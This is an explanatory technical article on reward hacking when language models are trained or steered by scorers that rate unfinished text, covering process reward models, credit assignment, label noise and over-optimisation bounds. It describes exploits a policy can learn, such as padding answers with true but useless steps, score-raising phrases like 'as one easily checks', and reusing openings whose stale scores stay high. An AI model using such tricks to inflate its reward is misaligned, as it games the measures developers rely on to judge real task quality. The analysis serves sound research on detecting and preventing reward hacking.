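# Reward hacking when a model's output is scored before it is finished

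## How a policy is trained against a scorer of unfinished text

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. The model writes answers, something scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring text more probable. Usually each answer is scored once, when it is complete. But a developer can also have a second model score the answer while the first is still writing it, after every reasoning step or even every word. This provides far more feedback per answer, but it also creates many more scores that the model can raise in ways unrelated to getting the answer right.

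### A problem in three steps

For example, a model might be asked how many pencils Maya has left after she buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives 8 away. It might write, "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. The answer is 28."

The policy is the model that writes the answer. It writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then sampling one. The probabilities depend only on the prefix, which is the question plus the answer so far. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reinforcement learning terms "state" for the prefix and "action" for the next token.

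Steps are longer units than tokens. The pencil answer has three steps, but it could have had two, since "3 × 12 − 8 = 28" would combine the first two. The rule that divides a solution into steps is called the segmentation. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat a solution as both a list of tokens and a list of steps, and note that the boundaries between steps come from rule-based detectors, strict output formats or special marker tokens.

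A prefix scorer is any model or rule that gives a number to a prefix. A per-token scorer does this after every token, and a step scorer does it after every step. A process reward model (PRM) is a trained step scorer, typically trained on solutions whose steps are labeled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the traditional labels as −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one, and notes that they concern the step itself, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. So a prefix scorer's number can represent whether the latest step is right, how likely the final answer is to be right, or how much reward is still to come. The next section separates these meanings. An outcome reward is a single number for the finished answer, such as 1 for "28" and 0 for anything else.

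### One round of training

In each round of training, the developer draws questions from a dataset and the policy writes several answers to each. Gao and colleagues used 1,024 questions per batch, with eight answers each, for their smaller models. Suppose the policy answers the pencil question just twice. One answer is the correct one above. The other makes a mistake in the middle: "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 26. The answer is 26."

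An outcome reward gives the first answer 1 and the second 0. The return is the sum of all rewards in one answer, and the reward-to-go at a given step is the sum from that step onward. Textbook reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so a point earned early counts for more than one earned late. Lambert explains that language model training usually doesn't discount them, because the whole answer is what matters.

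A raw score says little about whether an answer was good by the policy's own standards. The procedure therefore subtracts a baseline, for instance the average reward over the answers to the same question, and what remains is the advantage. Here the baseline is 0.5, so the right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. A baseline that does not depend on which token the policy chose leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. (One popular variant averages only the *other* answers to the question, which keeps an answer's own score out of its yardstick.)

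Then the procedure changes the policy's parameters, written θ, by an amount proportional to

$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

for each token. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that token $a_t$ becomes more probable after prefix $s_t$. The first, $A_t$, is the advantage. If it is positive the token becomes more probable, if negative less. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version of this procedure, also stops pushing a token once its probability has moved past a set ratio within the round. After that the policy writes fresh answers and the cycle starts again.

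Credit assignment is the rule that decides how much to reinforce each token or step, given the rewards. With a single outcome reward, the simplest rule gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The wrong answer's "3 × 12 = 36" is correct, but the update pushes it down as hard as it pushes down "36 − 8 = 26". In this pair, the right answer pushes "3 × 12 = 36" up by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Real answers seldom share their wording, so it can take many samples before training favors good steps over the bad steps that appeared with them. PPO reduces the problem with an extra model, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. But the value function also has to learn its predictions from the final scores.

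### One score at the end, or one after every step

An appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) writes out the usual arrangement as a string of rewards, one per token, in which every reward is zero except the last. Scoring unfinished text amounts to filling in the zeros. Suppose a step scorer gives 0.9 to each step of the right pencil answer, and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 to the steps of the wrong one. (The scores are invented for illustration.) If the baseline is the average of the two answers at the same step, the sums come out like this:

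| Step | Scores (right / wrong answer) | Reward-to-go (right / wrong) | Baseline | Advantage (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 2.0 | +0.7 / −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 1.1 | +0.7 / −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.35 / −0.35 |

The scores now show the slip at the step where it happened, but the update also penalizes the step before it. The first step of the wrong answer scored 0.9 and still has an advantage of −0.7, because its reward-to-go includes the two poor scores that followed. If each step got credit only for its own score, step 1 would have an advantage of zero in both answers and step 2 would have plus or minus 0.35, which is closer to how a teacher marks work. The credit horizon is the number of later rewards a step gets credit for. Neither extreme is obviously right, since a step can be correct in itself and still lead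 to a dead end.

Step scores are still attractive because, as the table shows, a three-step answer produces three signals instead of one, and these carry some information about which steps are at fault. Liu and colleagues call dense supervision the central advantage of PRMs because it reveals where reasoning starts to succeed or fail. Learned scorers can also rate answers to questions that have no reference solution, which a simple answer check cannot do.

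Recent handbooks disagree on whether scoring intermediate steps makes the reward harder to hack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates outcome rewards "easier to hack" and process rewards "harder to hack" in a comparison table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a process reward model (PRM) can introduce new reward hacking, since a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may come to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Both views have some merit. A good step scorer can distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess with invented working, which a check on the final answer cannot do. But it also gives rewards at points where the answer check gave none, which creates more places for scoring errors.

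The *Guide* also relies on a theorem about potential-based shaping, which adds a reward to each step equal to the change in some function of the state. The theorem shows that adding such rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. It does not cover step scores that are simply added up, as in the table, because they are not of this form.

### The combined objective

In practice developers often use both kinds of reward together. The objective in Gao and colleagues is a convenient template for the rest of the discussion:

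$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \sum_{t} r(q, s_{1:t}) + \text{Correct}(q, s) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ is the complete answer and $s_{1:t}$ is its first $t$ tokens. The expectation is over questions from the dataset and the policy's answers to them.

The first term sums the prefix scores and multiplies the total by a weight α. A step scorer contributes only at the end of each step. Summing the scores is called the sum-form of credit. The min-form, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as a remedy for hacking, instead gives an answer only its lowest step score. Under the sum-form, the scale of the scores determines whether an extra step can raise the total. An extra step can never lower the total if each score is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, whereas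 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the logarithm of that probability, which is never above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total.

The second term is the outcome reward, which is 1 or 0. It serves as an outcome anchor when it is combined with a prefix scorer to keep the policy from getting a high reward through step scores alone. How well this works depends on the weights. Gao and colleagues trained with a weight of 1 on the step scores, 5 on correctness and 0.1 on the last term. With these weights, five steps that each score a perfect 1 earn as much as a correct answer.

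The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen reference copy, normally the policy as it stood before this training. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference. The average of that logarithm over the answers the current policy writes is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, and at a weight of 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. That is small compared with a score of 5 for a correct answer, and many developers no longer use the penalty. Lambert notes that reasoning training, where a program can check the answers, often omits it entirely.

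### Reward hacking, and which kind counts as new

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in ways that do not serve the task the reward was meant to measure. Definitions vary in how much damage they require. Liu and colleagues require only that the model find a shortcut that raises its reward without completing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which training must shift probability towards outputs that maximise the stand-in reward while the true objective gets worse. An answer that reaches 28 and then rambles for a page is a hack under the looser definition and a borderline case under the stricter one. The looser definition is more useful here because problems tend to start with rambling that does no harm at first.

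Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which more optimisation keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early systematic study of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tracked it against the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is why so many later plots have KL on the horizontal axis. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the reward, on new questions as well as old ones, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

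Much reward hacking has nothing to do with unfinished text, and any learned scorer has blind spots. To find out what scoring along the way adds, researchers can apply the same scorer only once, at the end of the answer. If an exploit then disappears, it counts as a product of scoring unfinished text, but if it survives, it is a weakness the scorer already had.

If the policy adds true but useless remarks to the pencil answer, such as "36 is an even number", and the step scorer gives each one 0.9, the remarks raise the total reward. This exploit depends on adding up step scores, so it doesn't arise when the scorer reads the answer only once, at the end. But if the phrase "as one easily checks" raises the score even when the arithmetic is wrong, it works just as well on a finished answer. Step scoring didn't create that weakness, though it may reward the phrase more often.

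The label depends on the mechanism, not on what the text looks like. Wang and colleagues describe padding and stylistic tricks as the most common form of reward hacking with ordinary reward models, which score only complete answers. A scorer that favours long text will reward padding even if it scores each answer only once. Two policies could therefore produce the same bloated answers, one because scores are added up over partial answers and the other because the scorer favours length.

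The test also requires the scorer to stay the same, but published comparisons often change it. Gao and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on final outcomes, which scores the whole solution once, with one trained on step labels, which scores after every step. Any difference could come from the training labels or from the timing. Even with the same scorer, the test can mislead. A PRM that rates only the latest step will rate only "The answer is 26" at the end of the pencil answer, so an exploit in step 2 may disappear just because the PRM never scored that step. The test is still the best available way to make the distinction, but a result from it needs an explanation of the mechanism behind it.

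### Training a policy and steering one

Besides training a policy, a prefix scorer can choose among possible continuations while a model writes, without changing the model's parameters. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "prefix scorer" for a separate module that steers a frozen model, either by shifting the probability of each next token or by picking the best of several short blocks of text.

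Training a model against the scorer and using the scorer to steer a frozen model fail in different ways. In training, a trick that works once becomes more probable in the next round, so over thousands of rounds a rare accident can become common. Steering leaves the model unchanged and can only select from what it was already somewhat likely to write, although with enough candidates that includes some odd things. The same test for newness applies to steering, except that the comparison is with a system that lets the model finish several answers, scores each once, and keeps the best.

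## What a score for unfinished text means, and when it means nothing

A score for a finished answer to the pencil question is easy to interpret because the answer is either 28 or wrong. A score for an unfinished answer is harder to interpret because developers use similar-looking numbers, often between 0 and 1, for three different quantities. If a developer is wrong about which one a scorer measures, training can reward things nobody wanted.

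### Correctness, value and preference

Suppose the policy has so far written "3 × 12 = 38. Wait, let me redo that." What should the score be?

If a score for an unfinished solution stands for correctness, meaning whether the steps so far are right, it should be close to 0 when one of those steps is 3 × 12 = 38. Nothing the policy writes later will make that step right.

A value score is the chance that the prefix will be completed to a correct answer, so it depends on which model completes it. The same prefix might score 0.95 with a strong model, which will nearly always repair the slip, and 0.3 with a weak model that tends to repeat its own mistakes and so gets to 28 three times in ten.

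A score can also measure preference, meaning whether people would rather have this partial text than another. Most readers would choose a clean "3 × 12 = 36" over it, but would choose it over an opening about the history of pencils. Only the difference between two preference scores means anything, so this prefix's score means nothing by itself.

Researchers distinguish between these two kinds of score but don't name them consistently. Gao and colleagues define an outcome model as one that estimates whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer, and a process reward model (PRM) as one that estimates whether the steps so far are correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that other work also uses "PRM" for value models, which estimate whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in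 Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the most common way of training PRMs actually produces value models.

Correctness is also hard to define for steps that follow an error. If the policy follows "3 × 12 = 38" with "38 − 8 = 30", the subtraction is right, but 30 is the wrong value because 3 × 12 is 36. It is unclear whether to call that step correct. Gadetsky and colleagues avoid the question by labeling only the position of the first wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues delete every step after it from their training data. That is sensible, but it means the scorer has seen no labels for text that comes after a mistake, such as "Wait, let me redo that", so any score it gives there is a guess.

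### Why whole-answer training leaves partial scores open

Many developers already own a reward model for finished answers, and it is tempting to run it on unfinished ones. Such a model usually learns from pairs of complete answers to the same question, where a person has marked the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns scores $r$ into a probability of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

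Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the marks. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way may assign any value to a partial answer.

An example with two-token answers shows why. Suppose the better answer is "28 pencils" and the worse one is "26 pencils", with each word counted as one token. Here are three scorers, with invented numbers. The last column shows how often a steered model would begin with "28" if "28" and "26" were equally likely before steering, and steering multiplied each token's probability by $e$ to the power of its score.

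| Scorer | "28" | "28 pencils" | "26" | "26 pencils" | Steered model begins with "28" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | −5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.005% |

All three scorers fit the training data equally well, because training uses only the two columns for complete answers. In the proof, the score of a complete answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and training fixes the sum but not how it is split. Scorer C splits its score of 2 into −5 for the first token and +7 for the second. Scorer B is the case that Rashid and colleagues single out, in which every contribution before the last token is zero, so steering with it has no effect until that token.

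If a system instead finished both answers and scored each once, all three scorers would pick "28 pencils". So scorer C's failure passes the previous section's test for newness, because it happens only when a system scores unfinished answers.

The theorem shows only what may happen. The same network reads whole and partial texts, so its scores for partial ones carry over something from the whole ones, and a scorer is unlikely to be as perverse as C. How much carries over has to be measured. Rashid and colleagues (2024) ran a small check with 40 pairs of summaries, some cut to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length and some left whole. Two people picked the summary that looked more promising to complete. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries and 50%, 43% and 50% on the cut ones, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because there were only about ten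 pairs at each length. The people were also predicting how the summaries would turn out, so the check is better evidence about value than about preference.

### Giving a partial text the label of the whole

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on partial answers directly. They take each pair of complete answers, cut both after $i$ tokens, and let the two pieces inherit the labels of the answers they came from:

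$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^{w}_{1:i}) - r(y^{l}_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $y^w$ is the winning answer, $y^l$ the losing one, and the subscript marks the first $i$ tokens. The assumption that the winning answer also has the better beginning is often false. A losing answer can start with a correct "3 × 12 = 36" and go wrong later, while the winner starts with "3 × 12 = 38" and recovers. The inherited label then marks the incorrect opening as the better one.

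The assumption does less damage than this suggests, because over many pairs the errors average into something meaningful. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes give the probability that an answer continuing the first beats an answer continuing the second. Although the method starts from human preferences, it therefore learns a value score for partial text, which forecasts how well the answer will do if it is finished by whoever wrote the answers in the dataset.

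Inherited labels seem to help. A scorer trained with them steered a model that summarises Reddit posts to an average reward of 2.36, against 1.57 for a scorer trained only on whole summaries, with standard errors of about 0.2. A separate reward model for whole answers measured these rewards. On dialogue the averages were −0.88 and −0.97, a difference well within the noise.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how reward models' scores change as a text gets longer. The researchers used a public dataset of dialogues in which people had chosen between two replies, and cut both replies at various lengths. Reward models trained on whole replies ranked the beginning of the winner above the beginning of the loser 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Meanwhile, the gap between the two scores, which the researchers treat as the model's confidence, grew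 quickly. One reward model with 13 billion parameters reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens. So the gap can grow a lot without the model becoming much better at predicting the winner.

The scorers may not be entirely at fault, since five tokens rarely settle which reply will be better. In the same experiments, strong language models stood in for human judges of the partial replies. The whole-answer scorers agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length, so their scores were far from arbitrary as measures of preference. The labels inherited from the finished replies agreed with the judges less often, under 45% of the time at 5 tokens and under 65% at 50. The stand-in judges may share the scorers' biases, such as a bias toward fluent prose, which would inflate the scorers' agreement rate. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between value and preference. At five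 tokens, which reply people would like better so far seems nearly unrelated to which reply went on to win.

When the researchers steered a model with a scorer trained only on inherited labels, the model's replies also became repetitive, and a recipe for scrambled eggs broke down into lines like "Stir stir stir." To fix this, they discard any cut pair that a trusted whole-answer scorer ranks differently from the inherited label, and give less weight to pairs that it scores almost equally, which are mostly the short ones.

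Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical alternative, FaRMA, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. They first show how both earlier kinds of value score can underrate the start of the best answer. Suppose the best answer has beaten a decent rival once, and the rival has beaten two poor answers that open in the same way as the best one. At the point where the best answer and the rival diverge, the best answer's opening has one win in three, so inherited labels favor the rival's opening. Averaging over a model's own continuations, as Mudgal and colleagues do in controlled decoding, can also fail. If an opening leads to an answer worth 6 half the time and −6 the other half, its average is 0, and it loses to an opening that always leads to a 4.

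FaRMA's answer is to make a prefix worth as much as its best continuation. Training alternates between the usual comparison of whole answers and a second loss on prefixes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[V(y_{1:i}) - \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1})\Big]^2$$

The loss is zero when the score of a prefix equals the highest score it could have after one more token. Applying this loss at every length carries the score of the best possible ending back to the beginning, so the first opening in the example now scores 6. The maximum is practical to compute because the network scores every possible next token in one pass. On summaries, the method reached an average reward of 2.05, against 1.56 for inherited labels and 1.15 for averaging. On dialogue, it reached 1.80 against 1.63 for inherited labels, a difference about the size of the error.

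Scoring unfinished text by its best continuation has a fair rationale, since a score meant to improve a model shouldn't depend on how good the model already is. But this maximum assumes that the text will be finished perfectly, and a perfect finish can rescue almost any beginning. "3 × 12 = 38" scores nearly as high as "3 × 12 = 36", because some continuation corrects the slip and reaches the right final answer. The maximum of thousands of noisy estimates also tends to be too high. The second loss might not correct this, since the researchers take its prefixes only from winning answers.

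### Where step labels come from

For reasoning tasks, the most direct way to get labels is to have people mark each step. These labels measure correctness, but collecting them is slow and expensive. The best-known collection, PRM800K, yields about 265,000 training examples after Zhang and colleagues remove overlaps with their test questions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, popularised a cheaper way to label steps. They cut the solution after the step and have a language model, the completer, finish it eight times. A program then checks the eight final answers. The soft label is the fraction that are correct, and the hard label is 1 if any are. They explicitly define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is value, not correctness. Gao and colleagues also label steps with eight completions and a hard label.

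The hard label is very lenient. If each completion has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the step passes about 83% of the time. The same sum for other prefixes:

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance that the step passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

A hard label passes a prefix if any of its eight sampled completions succeeds, so a prefix with only about an 8% chance of success per completion passes half the time. Sampling more completions makes the label more lenient: with 16, a prefix with a 20% chance passes 97% of the time. The hard label therefore approximates FaRMA's best-continuation score, while a soft label approximates the average over continuations.

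Lenient labels also lose information. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the number of successes as a binomial draw from a hidden success rate, and shows that positive labels become less noisy as the number of successes rises. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, one success in eight suggests a true rate of about 20% and eight in eight suggests about 90%, but the hard label is 1 in both cases.

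Correct steps can also be labelled wrong. On a hard problem, a correct step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time is labelled wrong two times in three. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from four completers with human marks on 3,400 solutions. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer seldom solved. When the completer was a strong mathematical model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it repaired mistakes in the solutions it was completing.

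Testing each step of a ten-step solution with eight completions takes 80 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a way to find the first error with fewer. It labels the middle step, then searches only the later half if that step passes or the earlier half if it fails. This takes about four tests instead of ten, but it makes lucky completions more harmful. If one makes the middle step pass after an error has already occurred, the search moves to the later half and misses that error.

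Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, checked hard labels from seven completers against the human marks in PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and larger completers were no better than small ones. The errors carry over to a PRM trained on such labels, which gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37) and 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

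Two of these groups have tried to make value labels closer to measures of correctness. Xie and colleagues (2026) use a language model to discard successful completions that corrected the step under test. For steps near the first suspected error, Ding and colleagues divide the success rate from a prefix by the completer's success rate on the bare question, with a ceiling of 1. If a weak completer solves a question 25% of the time both from scratch and from the prefix, the prefix scores 1. If a strong completer's rate falls from 90% to 45%, the prefix scores 0.5.

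A scorer's strengths clearly depend on the source of its labels. Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on each kind of label and tested how well they could find the first wrong step in a solution and pick the best of eight complete answers. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on clean ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy of the answer picked from eight |
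|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The scorers' order reverses from one test to the other. The differences in the last column are small and deserve little weight, since a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat all three scorers at 66.2%. The differences in error-finding are large. Deep supervision of reasoning is supposed to evaluate the reasoning, yet the labels that came from checking final answers were the worst at finding errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore treats judging final answers and detecting errors in the steps as separate properties, and calls for a step-level measure alongside any outcome accuracy.

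### When the policy changes and the score does not

A value score for unfinished text is a prediction of how well a particular model will finish it, so the score can become outdated as training changes that model. A correct step such as "3 × 12 = 36" stays correct however much the model is trained.

Sometimes the score is based on completions from the wrong model. Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters that solved 25% of the problems on MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics. Their step labels came from completions by a larger model that solved 58%. A step could earn a label of 1 because the larger model could still reach the right answer from it, even if the policy was unlikely to.

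Even a scorer that perfectly matches the policy at first becomes outdated as training changes the policy. Suppose that, before training, the policy finishes correctly 60% of the time after starting by trial and error and 30% of the time after setting up an equation. If training raises the second figure to 90%, a frozen scorer still gives 0.6 to trial and error and 0.3 to the equation, so it pushes the policy towards what is now the worse method.

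A policy can exploit the score for unfinished text if it becomes worse at finishing than the completer, the older model whose endings the score is based on. An opening such as "Let x be the number of pencils left" might score 0.9 because the completer usually finished well from there. If the developer adds up step scores, the policy gets the 0.9 for that opening whatever it writes next. Training can make the opening appear in every answer while the endings get worse, and the opening will still score 0.9 because the score reflects the completer's endings.

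This exploit is new in the sense used here because it arises only when a scorer rates unfinished text. A value score for partial text depends on the model that will finish it, so the score can become outdated as the policy changes. A finished answer leaves nothing to forecast, so a scorer used only at that point avoids this problem. Scores can also go wrong when the policy starts to write in ways the scorer never saw in training, but that affects finished answers too. Choosing among partial texts with a frozen model keeps the scores from becoming outdated, although search can still favor texts that the scorer overrates.

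PPO's value function, from the previous section, forecasts much the same quantity without this trouble. PPO retrains it every round on the policy's latest answers and uses it mainly as a baseline, so its mistakes mostly add noise and do not count as reward. A value score used as a reward lacks these protections unless the developer keeps updating the scorer during training. Rashid and colleagues (2024) make a related complaint about controlled decoding, whose scorer needs new sampled completions and retraining for every new base model, and reinforcement learning produces a new model every round.

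## Choosing among partial texts during generation

Steering a frozen model avoids outdated scores, but the number of choices it involves creates a different problem. Each time a system keeps a piece of text because of its score, it moves the output towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including text it rates highly by mistake. This happens once when a system picks the best of several finished answers, but it can happen hundreds of times in one answer when the system picks among unfinished texts.

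### Tokens, blocks and steps

Reward-guided decoding makes a choice at every token. In the version that Rashid and colleagues (2024) describe, the system takes the few most probable next tokens, appends each one to the prefix $s$ and has the scorer rate the results. Each candidate token $v$ gets a total,

$$\log \pi(v \mid s) + \beta \, r(s, v)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own probability, $r$ is the score of the lengthened prefix and $\beta$ is a weight. The system turns the totals back into probabilities and samples from them.

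Suppose the pencil answer has reached "36 − 8 =". The model gives "28" a probability of 80% and "26" a probability of 20%, but the scorer wrongly rates "26" one point higher. The chance of writing "26" rises to 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 2, and 97% with β at 5. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence at each token if the scorer is an exact value function, which a learned scorer only approximates.

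Block-by-block best-of-K chooses less often, once per block of, say, 16 or 32 tokens. The model writes K candidate blocks from the same prefix. The scorer rates the prefix with each block attached, and the system keeps the highest-scoring block and continues from there. If the block is as long as the whole answer, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, which writes N complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

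Beam search keeps several partial answers at once. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses it with a step scorer trained to predict how likely a partial answer is to lead to a correct one. With 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps and the system keeps the four with the highest scores. The model then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again, and this repeats for up to 40 rounds. At the end, the system adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

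### How the pressure adds up

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that best-of-K moves the output by a KL divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats, whatever the scorer. To see why, arrange every answer the model could write from the lowest score to the highest, and let $u$ be an answer's position on a line from 0 to 1, where each answer takes up a length equal to its probability. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. The best of K samples lands at $u$ with density $K u^{K-1}$, so it lands at the very top K times as often. The bound is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers:

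$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \log\left(K u^{K-1}\right) du = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For K = 16 this is 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the bounds add across blocks, so choosing the best of 16 at each of ten blocks can move the output by up to 18.4 nats. Choosing once among N finished answers has the same bound only when N is about 250 million. The block method writes 16 answers' worth of text, but its blocks could in principle combine into 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) answers.

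These figures, including the 250 million, are upper bounds, and the true divergence can be far smaller. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can never move this model by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when every possible text is improbable. If no answer has a probability above 1 in 10,000, best-of-16 falls short of the bound by at most 0.05 nats. Long answers usually meet that condition, but short blocks often don't. After "36 − 8 =", for example, most of the 16 candidates may start with "28", and choosing among near-copies changes little.

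Even so, experiments confirm that frequent selection has a much stronger effect per sample. Mudgal and colleagues used the length of a reply as the reward, which leaves no room for error in the reward. Choosing among six candidates per block gave about the same length and estimated divergence as choosing among 50 whole replies. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested several rewards at once, scoring replies by the lowest. With replies of up to 256 tokens and blocks of 16, choosing among four candidates per block gave a higher reward than choosing the best of 16 whole replies. The formula's upper limit on divergence is 10.2 nats for sixteen such block selections and 1.84 nats for the whole-reply method.

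Optimizing a reward more strongly helps only if the reward is right. When Mudgal and colleagues replaced length with a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness, block selection still beat the unsteered model comfortably. But it won fewer comparisons than whole-reply selection at the same estimated divergence, and shorter blocks generally worsened the tradeoff between wins and divergence. Some of this gap may come from the divergence estimate, which uses an upper bound and so probably overstates how far the short blocks moved the model. The prefix scorers were also less accurate, agreeing with people on 63% of held-out pairs of whole replies, against 71% for the ordinary reward model.

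### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

The usual way to measure the damage comes from Gao and colleagues (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and called it the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. Then they optimised against the proxies and watched the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

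$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is not the steering weight). The gold score rises until $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The gain is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

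If a proxy's curve peaked at 4 nats, the gain would be gone at 16 nats, and ten rounds of best-of-16 could in principle go past that point. This estimate assumes that the curve also applies to block selection, which may have a different one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and they warn against using KL to compare different methods.

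Random scoring errors can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Some of the apparent gain is noise, so the true gain is smaller than the scores suggest, but expected quality never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that a falling gold score must reflect some other kind of error. One possibility is that the scorer consistently overrates a type of text that a weak search seldom finds.

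How far a scorer can be pushed also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to 8,192. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is now the KL budget, not a number of candidates. Once the budget exceeds about log M, spending more of it brings no further gain. The fit is very good, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm does almost as well as its square root.

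They tested only scorers of whole answers. If the law also holds for prefix scorers, it counts against frequent selection. Doubling the number of blocks doubles the bound on the divergence, while doubling the bound by raising M requires squaring M, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

### Beam search past its peak

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply similar reasoning to a single round of beam search. They assume that one of $n$ candidates is right, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that the scorer adds noise of size σ to every score. The best of many wrong candidates gets a lucky score, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ above its true quality. This luck cancels the right candidate's lead when the pool reaches

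$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The pool is about 3 when the lead equals the noise, about 8 when it is twice the noise, and about 91 when it is three times the noise. So a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

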